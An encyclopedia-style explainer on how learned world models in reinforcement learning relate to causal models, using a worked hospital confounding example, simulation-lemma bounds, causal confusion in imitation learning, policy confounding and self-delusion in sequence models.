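# Learned world models and causal models: how they relate and which a policy needs

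## What are a learned world model and a causal model?

In artificial intelligence, a *world model* is whatever an agent has learned, explicitly or implicitly, that can be used to predict how its environment will respond. A robot can use one to estimate where a cup will end up before pushing it. A *causal model* gives the distribution of its variables under interventions as well as passive observation. A hospital can use such a model to work out how many patients would recover under a new treatment rule before anyone tries it. Research on world models developed mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave causal models much of their present form.

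Learned world models and causal models both matter to the design of a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on its observations and any goal it has. Choosing well requires some estimate of each action's effects. Engineers usually get that estimate by training a network to predict, and they judge the network by how well it predicts. A network that predicts well may still estimate the effects of actions badly, depending on where its training data came from and what changes between training and use.

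### Explicit and implicit world models

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the modern term to Craik and finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers value world models mainly for representing the present situation compactly, others mainly for generating possible futures.

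In its narrowest and most precise sense, often used in model-based reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *World Models*). The transition function, or *transition model*, is written P(s'|s,a) and gives the probability of each next state s' given the present state s and action a. In chess, the state is the position on the board (plus a few facts such as castling rights), and the transition model combines the rules with the opponent's habits. The state must contain everything from the past that helps predict the future, because P(s'|s,a) makes no other use of history. Repeatedly drawing an action from a policy and a next state from the model generates an imagined future, called a rollout.

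Real agents seldom observe the full state. A robot's camera images, for example, do not show a cup behind a box. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore conditions the prediction on the history of observations and actions. The prediction then averages over all the states consistent with that history. What the agent does not observe matters a great deal for causal questions, as in the hospital example below.

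A world model is explicit when it is a component that an engineer can query with a state and an action to get a prediction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an example, Dreamer 4. One network compresses each video frame of the game Minecraft into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation. A second network takes the past representations and the player's mouse and keyboard actions and generates the next representation. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the second network, without interacting with the game. The training data were 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recorded data alone.

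Video simulators are also explicit models, but people can watch and steer their output directly. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes a system that lets users move the camera, add characters or change the weather while the scene is running. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the system's debut to 27 October 2026 and reports that Google acknowledged that objects and visual details can drift over time. Google opened the system to its top-tier AI subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

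An implicit world model is what an agent has learned about its environment, stored inside the network that chooses actions or produces text, with no separate component to query. Zhu gives the example of Fast-WAM, a robot-control model that learns to predict both future video and actions during training. In use it outputs only actions, yet it performs competitively with systems that generate both. Whatever it learned about the world from video must therefore be in its internal representations. Language models are the other common case. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed representations of the board. Zhu cautions that a model that produces plausible sequences may not accurately predict the effects of actions, especially under unfamiliar interventions.

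### How accuracy is measured

The simplest measure of a learned world model is one-step error, the difference between the next state it predicts from a recorded state and action and the next state in the record. For latent models, the comparison is usually between representations. Zhu points out that an encoder that maps every observation to the same constant makes the next representation perfectly predictable but is useless for any decision. Designers have to add something to the training objective to prevent this.

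Rollout error is a harder test because the model has to continue from its own predictions instead of recorded states. Hafner and colleagues gave the model 320 frames of context and compared the next 16 frames it generated with real video. Those 16 frames cover less than a second at the game's 20 frames per second, whereas an experienced human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to reach a diamond. They also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of the game. This second test is closer to what a policy requires, but it produces a count of successes rather than an error rate.

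The average error also depends on which data it is averaged over. A model can have a tiny average error on recorded play and still be badly wrong in situations that the recorded players avoided. If the model wrongly predicts reward in those situations, nothing in the data corrects it, and a policy that learns inside the model may seek them out.

### How small errors grow

The link between one-step error and long rollouts is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, that the model's one-step error never exceeds ε, and that the model stretches any difference between two starting states by at most a factor L. After one step the prediction is off by at most ε. In the next step the model stretches that error to at most Lε and adds a fresh error of up to ε. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) carries this forward to K steps and arrives at a bound of

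ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

The multiplier on ε depends strongly on L. Over 20 steps, it is about 5 if L is 0.8, 20 if L is 1, and about 187 if L is 1.2. Small errors stay small when the system is stable (L below 1) but grow exponentially with the number of steps when it is unstable (L above 1).

What an agent cares about is usually reward, and for reward the standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows. Take the real environment and a model of it, with the same states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Assume that in every state, and whatever the policy does there, two things hold:

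- The model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε, adding up the absolute differences over all next states.
- The model's expected reward differs from the true one by at most η.

Then for every policy and every starting state, the expected discounted reward in the model differs from that in the environment by at most

η/(1 − γ) + γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, and the effect of transition errors grows with its square. A transition error of ε means the model puts probability ε/2 on the wrong states at each step, and being in a wrong state can reduce the total reward by up to a whole horizon's worth. That loss can occur at every step, so it is multiplied by the horizon again.

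For a task of exactly H steps without discounting, the bound becomes ηH + εH(H − 1)/4. If the model's rewards are exact and it misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, then η = 0 and ε = 0.02. The table shows how the bound grows in this case, and its last column uses a sharper bound that Lobel and Parr derive.

| Steps | Largest possible total reward | Classic bound on the error | Sharper bound |
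|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

At 1,000 steps, the classic bound exceeds the largest possible reward, so it is uninformative. Its derivation adds newly misplaced probability at every step without limit, so the total can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and true distributions, which is still at least (1 − ε/2)^t after t steps. Their bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because they give an example that attains it. In the example's real environment, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the model, that state has probability ε/2 per step of moving to a dead end with no reward. If that probability is 1%, the model is nearly correct about a single step, but the reward it predicts over a thousand steps is far too low.

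The lemma also limits a policy's *regret*, which is how far its expected result falls short of the best achievable. If an agent adopts the policy that looks best in the model, its regret in the real environment is at most twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one, each by as much as the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from what the model learns to get right, since the analysis can't be tightened any further.

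The lemma's demanding assumption is that the error bound holds in every state, whatever the policy does there, which no one can check from recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version for error averaged over the data, which is what training reduces. Its bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon, and it adds a term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the one that collected the data. Low average error is therefore a strong guarantee only when the two policies behave much alike.

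These are worst cases, and measured errors do not always grow so fast. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models on simple simulated tasks with rollouts of increasing length. The error of one model, MoSim, was relatively low at first, then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three rose much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

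Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a similar difference between short and long range in planning. The study compared three trained versions of a latent world model, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven, on steering a point through a door between two rooms. More accurate versions succeeded more often when the goal was nearby. For distant goals, the least accurate version was the best planner by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. The study used one simple task and a single training seed, so it cannot show how common such reversals are, but it does show that one-step accuracy alone is not enough to rank models for long tasks.

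The errors discussed so far are errors in P(s'|s,a), and the lemma assumes that the true P(s'|s,a) describes what happens when the agent itself chooses a. If the data record somebody else's choices, a model can match the data perfectly and still not describe what happens when the agent chooses. Stating that difference exactly requires a causal model.

### Causal models and the hospital example

A hypothetical hospital treats one disease with one drug. Half of its patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors can see how ill each patient is and give the drug mostly to severe cases. The drug improves the chance of recovery in both groups.

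| | Severe patients | Mild patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that doctors give the drug | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of recovery with the drug | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of recovery without the drug | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The table lists the mechanisms for how patients arrive, how doctors decide and how the disease responds. In the corresponding graph, arrows run from severity to both treatment and recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is thus a *confounder*, a common cause of an action and its outcome that makes their correlation differ from the action's effect.

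Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the standard definitions. A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph without cycles and a joint probability distribution that factors along it, with one factor for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Writing s for severity, d for treatment and r for recovery, the hospital's network is

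P(s, d, r) = P(s) P(d|s) P(r|s,d).

This alone has no causal content. The rules of probability equally allow P(r) P(d|r) P(s|r,d), which yields the same joint distribution from a graph in which recovery comes first and the arrows run backwards. What makes a network causal is its behaviour under intervention. An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A *causal Bayesian network* is one in which the result of any intervention follows from the *truncated factorisation*: delete the factors of the variables that the intervention sets, keep all the others as they were, and give probability zero to any outcome that contradicts the values set. In symbols,

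P(v|do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ|paᵢ) over all variables outside X,

for every outcome v that agrees with x, where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i.

In the hospital, an order to give everyone the drug removes the factor P(d|s), because the doctors no longer decide who gets it. The remaining factors are P(s) P(r|s,d), with d fixed at "drug". Half of the patients are still severe cases, and the disease responds as before. Looking up the patients who received the drug, by contrast, leaves the doctors' rule in force and selects mostly severe cases. The backward network fails the test because deleting its factor for treatment would leave recovery unchanged, as though the drug did nothing.

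Richens and Everitt also define soft interventions, which replace a variable's factor with a new one and need not fix the variable to a single value. If the hospital hands treatment decisions to a computer program, the program's policy replaces P(d|s) in the product. Deploying a policy is therefore a soft intervention, even when the policy came from records of what the doctors did.

A *structural causal model* is more detailed. It makes each variable a function of its direct causes and hidden noise, for example r = f(s, d, u), and gives the noise a probability distribution. All the randomness is now in u, which stands for everything about a patient that the grade "severe" or "mild" leaves out. One such model for the hospital draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and has the patient recover whenever u is below the entry in the recovery table. Averaging over the noise gives back the causal Bayesian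 network, but the network doesn't determine a single structural causal model, because many different functions average out to the same table. The extra detail helps answer questions about a particular patient, because what has already happened to that patient is evidence about their u.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. The hospital has questions at each level.

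| Level | A question in the hospital | Model that fixes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of the patients who received the drug recovered? | The joint distribution |
| Intervention | What share would recover if every patient received the drug? | A causal Bayesian network |
| Counterfactual | This severe patient went without the drug and did not recover. Would the drug have saved them? | In general, a structural causal model |

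An associational question has the form P(r|d), and complete records are enough to answer it. An interventional question has the form P(r|do(d)), and answering it from those records also requires assumptions about causes. A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened if some fact had been different, for example if a patient who did not get the drug had received it. No trial can observe both outcomes in the same person. Each level includes the ones below it, but knowledge of a lower level is almost never enough to answer the questions of a higher one, in a sense that the causal hierarchy theorem makes precise.

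A transition model, P(s'|s,a), is a conditional probability, so by its form it belongs to association in this scheme. But a planner uses it to compare what would happen if the agent took one action or another, which is intervention. In the hospital example, the conditional and interventional probabilities are the same if the model's state includes severity, but they differ if the model includes only treatment and outcome.

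Machine learning papers sometimes use causal terms in ways that can mislead. Hafner and colleagues describe a person as interacting "counterfactually" with Dreamer 4 when the person starts from a recorded image and tries out their own actions. In Pearl's terms, the person is asking interventional questions, because the model predicts forward from that image without using what happened next in the recording.

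The word "causal" has a second meaning. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, divides its input into small units called tokens and uses attention to combine information from them. In "causal attention", each token draws only on present and past tokens. Dreamer 4 and most language models use causal attention, which lets them generate video or text in order, one piece after another. A network with causal attention could learn to predict recovery very well from the hospital's records, with every treatment placed before its outcome, but the restriction on attention would not help separate the effect of the drug from the doctors' choice of whom to give it to.

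## When does predicting the result of an action amount to knowing its effect?

A transition model trained on records estimates P(s'|s,a), but a planner needs P(s'|s,do(a)). The two are equal under a few conditions. When these conditions fail, a model can predict the records perfectly and still rank the actions in the wrong order.

### The conditions

Let u stand for everything that influences the outcome but is missing from the state. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two quantities for expected reward. For the next state they are

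P(s'|s,a) = Σᵤ P(s'|s,a,u) P(u|s,a)

P(s'|s,do(a)) = Σᵤ P(s'|s,a,u) P(u|s).

The first factor is the same in both lines because the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action. The lines differ only in how they weight the hidden factors u. In the records, the weights are P(u|s,a), the proportions found in state s when somebody chose a, but for an agent that sets a itself they are P(u|s), the proportions found in state s overall. If the action carries no information about u once the state is known, these weights are equal and the two lines agree.

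Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, name the assumptions under which a world model's transition probabilities have this causal reading:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The state contains every common cause of the action and the outcome, or somebody randomised the actions.
- **Positivity.** Every action had some chance of occurring in every relevant state.
- **Consistency.** An action means the same thing in the records as in use.

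Otherwise, they write, the transition model is "only a predictive conditional". Positivity would fail in the hospital if doctors gave the drug to every severe patient. The records would then include no untreated severe patients, but a network would still output a prediction for such a patient, extrapolated from other patients. Consistency would fail if "drug" in the records meant a supervised course but the new program sent patients home with tablets.

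The usual accuracy tests cannot detect a hidden confounder, because the held-out records come from the same doctors as the training records. Testing on them therefore measures how well the model estimates P(s'|s,a).

### An agent that learns from its own actions

A reinforcement learning agent in a fully observed environment chooses its action using only the state and perhaps some random numbers, so the action and the next state have no hidden common cause. Many agents also take a random action with a small probability at every step, so they have some chance of trying every action in every state they reach. The transition model they learn is then a causal model of their own actions, even if nobody designed it to be one.

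*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) proves a related result about the causal graph. The agent's own trajectories identify which inputs (state variables or actions) directly affect which results (the next state or reward) under two assumptions. The first is that no unobserved variable influences both an input and a result. The second is that any independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than two effects that cancel. A causal model of the agent's own actions is only part of a causal model of the environment. In the paper's example, an agent pulls a lever to open a door, and a light comes on when the door is open. The agent can know exactly what pulling the lever does without knowing whether switching on the light by hand would open the door.

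The argument doesn't automatically cover agents that learn from recordings of people's behaviour, such as Dreamer 4. A Minecraft player who remembers a cave from several minutes ago may dig straight towards it. If the model's context no longer includes the cave, the recorded digging will lead to caves more often than digging would for an agent that picked the direction itself.

### The hospital without severity

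Suppose the hospital's records list treatment and recovery but not severity. Doctors give the drug to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, and the two groups are equally large, so half of all patients receive it. Of those who receive it, 90% are severe. Of those who don't, 10% are. An accurate predictor trained on the records therefore gives

P(recovery|drug) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

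P(recovery|no drug) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75.

If the hospital set the treatment for everyone, half of the patients would be severe either way:

P(recovery|do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery|do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

In the doctors' records, the drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 21 percentage points, but it actually raises it by 15. A program that learned from these records and chose the treatment with the higher predicted recovery rate would withhold the drug from everyone. It would predict that 75% of patients would recover, but only 55% would, compared with 64.5% under the doctors' own practice.

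More records of the same kind won't correct the estimate for the drug, and neither will a larger network. Going from 1,000 patients to a million reduces the standard error from about 2 percentage points to less than 0.1, but the estimate still settles on 0.54 rather than 0.70.

Deployment may not reveal the program's mistake either. The program treats nobody, so its new records contain only untreated patients, 55% of whom recover. As these records accumulate, the estimate for "no drug" falls from 0.75 towards 0.55, while the estimate for "drug" stays at 0.54 because no new patient receives it. The program keeps withholding the drug, and its predicted recovery rate for these untreated patients becomes nearly exact.

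Adding severity to the state corrects the model. The predictor then learns the four recovery rates in the original table, which are higher with the drug in both groups. Averaging over the two equal groups gives a recovery rate of 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Extra information can also make a policy worse. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from the expert's observations, and the agent takes the predicted action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, since a driver who is already braking usually continues. But a policy that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking. With the dashboard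 masked, the network has to use the view of the road and drives well.

Severity helped in the hospital because it influences the doctors' decision, whereas the brake light comes on as a result of the driver's decision. The policy needs to match P(a|do(x)), which is what the expert would do if somebody set the observation x from outside. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

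De Haan and colleagues measured the problem by training identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks (two control problems and three Atari games). One version also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Both versions predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly, but the version with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other version but scored lower when playing.

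They found the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published on driving in a realistic video game. One policy received the car's past positions as input and the other did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

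The policy with the better predictions drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, an explanation that does not appear in the original study. The table alone does not rule out other explanations.

Their fix first trains one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the input variables. It then tests the subsets, either by comparing the rewards that the resulting policies earn in trial runs or by asking the expert what to do in situations where those policies choose different actions. On the two control problems, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance, and the method found the true causes. On the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert queries did not. The method also needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful variables, which camera images are not. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues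 (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid expert queries by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a true cause, and they demonstrate it on two simple control systems.

Later researchers have found causal confusion in other kinds of learning. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes three robot tasks in which a system had to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The system relied on the wrong features even when it had many comparisons to learn from. Pretraining on large datasets hasn't removed the problem either. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained robot policies combining vision and language still react to irrelevant objects in view.

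Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning because each known case has needed its own fix or costly queries to an expert. They also note that some researchers dispute the diagnosis and blame small mistakes that carry a policy into unfamiliar situations, rather than a mistake about causes.

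Guo and colleagues analyse a new case that more data provably cannot fix. A small network learns to correct the actions of a large robot model from examples in which a human operator took over. The training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can copy that action with the sign reversed, which cancels the large model's contribution. It must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few examples. Guo and colleagues fixed this by removing that input. With two hours of human data, the resulting system raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

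### Policy confounding

An agent that gathers its own data can still create misleading correlations through its habits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. In their Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it, and must reach the goal of the same colour. It gets +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and a small penalty per step.

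Once the agent has settled on one route for green and another for purple, its location reveals the signal, so the network can forget the signal without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues define the problem with the do-operator. A representation Φ(s), meaning the part of the state that the network keeps, is confounded by a policy π if

R^π(Φ(s),a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)),a)

for some state and action, or if the same inequality holds for the next representation. Here R^π is the reward seen while following π. Suppose that the representation keeps only location. An agent that arrives at the green goal by its usual route always gets +1. An agent that somebody places there may get +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

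To test this, they trained agents in the ordinary maze and then added ice that pushed them from one route to the other. PPO, an algorithm that trains only on data from its current policy, did better on the icy maze at first and then got worse as its policy settled. DQN, which also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, kept performing optimally. Its performance held up when it stored the last 100,000 experiences but fell when it stored only the last 10,000.

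The agent did not meet the conditions for a causal model, even though it had all the information it needed and had explored earlier in training. The network dropped the signal, which affects both the route and the correct goal. Once the policy settled, it also stopped producing cases in which the route and signal disagreed. An exploring agent's transition model is causal only if it keeps every relevant input that the policy used, and it stays causal only while the data remain varied.

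*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows how quickly the variety disappears. The agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. Under a completely random policy, the agent already has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the last cell before the door. When the policy picks the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%, so the data contain almost no visits without the key, which would show why it matters.

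Suau found that the training signal affects how well agents cope with altered environments. Some algorithms reinforce an action according to the total reward that follows it. Others use the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the average for that representation. The advantage gives rare cases more weight, and agents trained on it coped with the alterations in all three gridworlds tested. Rescaling the advantages within each training batch, as most PPO implementations do, removed the benefit. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

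### Self-delusion in sequence models

Sequence models such as language models add a further complication, because their own past actions become part of their input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model is trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew beforehand. In its training data, opening either box always led to a prize, so it correctly predicts P(prize|a) = 1. If the model then chooses a box itself, it has no information about which one holds the prize, so P(prize|do(a)) = 1/2, but it still predicts 1.

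The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose a model learns from records that omit severity, then orders treatments at random at the doctors' overall rates, giving the drug half of the time. The probability that a patient was severely ill was 0.9 when a doctor ordered the drug, but it is 0.5 when the model orders it at random. If the model conditions on its own order as though a doctor had written it, all its later predictions and prescriptions will fit a patient who is probably severely ill.

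Such errors can reinforce themselves over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert may count its own choices as the expert's. Each time it chooses machine 3, it then multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any given rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so they double even when machine 3 loses.

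In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, this model settled on a wrong machine. Ortega and colleagues also ran a version that treats its own choices as interventions, so it drops the factor of 6 and learns only from the payouts. This version found the best machine in all three runs. Six short runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic holds in general for these probabilities.

For a language model, the hidden variable is whatever the writers of its training text knew but did not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses at random that an author is called Maxwell. In human writing, a name in the text is good evidence that the writer knew it, so the model then treats its own guess as a fact.

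The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden variable, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues show that recorded demonstrations alone are otherwise not enough, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert states what they would have done at each point. The expert must know the hidden variable and be available throughout training.

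Douglas and colleagues instead retrained a model on the results of its own actions and tested it on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never changed. The other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew them. They measured delusion by comparing the model's predicted chance that the lock was open with the true chance, and retraining reduced it from 1.39 to 0.18. The model found the right combination about as often as before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), as expected, because retraining gave it no way to see the five hidden settings.

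Douglas and colleagues also identify a similar mistake about future actions. In a game of three moves, a player who picks diamonds every time always wins, a player who starts with hearts wins half of the time, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, two-thirds of winners started with hearts, because those who started with diamonds usually picked something else later. A model that imitates winners therefore tends to start with hearts, even though it would keep picking diamonds and win if it started with diamonds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successes converges to optimal play, provided that the initial model has some chance of choosing every action.

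*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats causal confusion and self-delusion as special cases of hidden confounding. In the braking example, the hidden confounder is the hazard that made the driver brake.

### Remedies and what they cost

Randomising the action removes confounding even when nobody knows what the confounder is. If the hospital assigned the drug by coin flip to 1,000 patients, it would find an effect of about 15 percentage points with a standard error of 3, a better estimate than it could get from a million of the original records. However, 62.5% of the patients would recover during the trial, compared with 64.5% under the doctors' judgement, or about 20 fewer recoveries.

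A learning agent that explores applies the same remedy on a smaller scale. In the Frozen T-Maze, replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the bad habit, and so did keeping 10% of actions random in DQN with the small replay buffer. In the key-and-door task, random noise was not enough. Suau and colleagues point out that random actions are often too dangerous in safety-critical systems, and that too much noise changes which policy is best.

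Where nobody can randomise, the hospital can record the confounder and *adjust* for it by estimating the effect separately for severe and mild patients, then averaging over the population: P(r|do(d)) = Σₛ P(r|s,d) P(s). Someone has to know which variables to include, and cannot confirm from the data that the list is complete. Including the wrong variables can also bias the estimate. For example, adjusting for a symptom measured after treatment could remove part of the drug's real effect.

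Adjustment also needs more data than a trial, because the informative cases are rare. Of 1,000 recorded patients, only about 50 are severe and untreated, and about 50 are mild and treated. To get the same precision, the hospital would need nearly twice as many records as it would need patients in a trial.

Sometimes the records contain only a *proxy*, an imperfect measurement of the confounder. Suppose a nurse's note on severity is correct for 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients. Adjusting for the note as if it were true severity gives recovery rates of 0.57 with the drug and 0.72 without, so the drug still looks harmful. If the hospital knows the note's error rates, it can correct for them exactly. For example, 74% of treated patients are labeled severe, so the share x who are truly severe must satisfy 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.74, which gives x = 0.9. The same calculation for recovered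 and unrecovered patients rebuilds the full table.

In this example, the method assumes that the error rates are known and that the errors are unrelated to treatment or recovery once severity is fixed. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that PACE, their proxy method for recorded data, earned 65% more reward under confounding in their own benchmarks.

An *instrument* is a variable that changes the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For example, drug deliveries might fail on random days, leading doctors to give the drug to only 50% of severe patients instead of 90%, while treating mild patients as usual. The share of patients treated would then fall from 50% to 30%, and recovery would fall from 64.5% to 60.5%. Dividing the 4-point drop in recovery by the 20-point drop in treatment gives an effect of 0.20, without any record of severity. This is the correct effect for severe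 patients, the only ones whose treatment changed, but the average effect over all patients is 0.15. The estimate would be wrong if failed deliveries also delayed other medicines.

If none of these options is available, the records still place *bounds* on the effect. Half of the patients received the drug, and 54% of that half recovered, which is 27% of all patients. If the other half had also received it, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so P(recovery|do(drug)) lies between 0.27 and 0.77. The same reasoning puts P(recovery|do(no drug)) between 0.375 and 0.875. The drug's effect is therefore between −0.605 and +0.395.

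The hospital can narrow the range by making assumptions. If it assumes that the patients who are given the drug would do worse than other patients with or without it, the lower limit rises to −0.21. This equals the naive predictor's estimate of the drug's effect, which is now the worst case. The range still includes zero, so the hospital can't tell from the records whether the drug helps, but it has a reason to run a trial before withdrawing it.

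## What does an accurate world model leave open when the environment changes?

An agent that observes the full state and explores enough can learn exactly what its own actions do. But the environment can also change for other reasons. For example, a hospital may introduce a second medicine, or an engineer may lock a valve in one position. Even a perfect transition model may not determine what happens after such a change.

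### Two variables that change together

Suppose an environment's state consists of two variables, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. Both are redrawn at every step from the same distribution, regardless of the previous state and the agent's action. Each variable equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the two agree with probability 0.9. The transition model therefore gives probability 0.45 to both being 1, 0.45 to both being 0, and 0.05 to each mixed outcome.

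At least three mechanisms produce these numbers. X could be a fair coin toss that Y copies correctly 90% of the time. Y could be the coin toss and X the imperfect copy. Or both could copy a hidden coin toss, X always correctly and Y 90% of the time. The mechanisms give different results only when somebody sets one of the variables from outside.

| Mechanism | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Chance that X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
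|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If X causes Y, forcing X to 1 leaves Y's mechanism in place, so Y copies the forced value with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, forcing X removes the arrow from Y to X, and Y remains a fair coin toss. Suppose somebody has forced X to 1 and an agent can pay 0.7 for a ticket that returns 1 if Y = 1. The agent should buy the ticket if X causes Y and refuse it if Y causes X.

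In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe a two-variable state of this kind and point out that almost every transition function is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction between the variables. An agent can still plan optimally for goals in its training environment without knowing the direction, because its plans consist of its own actions and the transition model gives their results. The direction matters when somebody else holds X fixed.

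The difficulty is with changes made within a single step. If someone resets X between steps, the agent can treat the result as a new starting state and predict from there. This works as long as the training data included that state and no hidden factor influenced both the old value of X and what happens next. Recording the state more often can also help. If X always changes a moment before Y, a model with shorter steps can use the new X to predict Y. But the record would look the same if a hidden variable set X first and Y a moment later.

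### The causal hierarchy theorem

The X and Y example illustrates a general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, about Pearl's three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) starts from a structural causal model of the true system. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the true one on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level questions. The theorem states that the hierarchy almost never collapses.

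"Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random from all the models with a given set of variables has zero probability of containing a collapse. This assumes the distribution is smooth, meaning that it puts no lump of probability on special cases. Exceptions can still exist, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half.

For every structural causal model, without exception, another model produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the original model's variables are correlated, Bareinboim and colleagues can build the other model by making every variable depend on one hidden variable, so that setting one of them never affects the rest.

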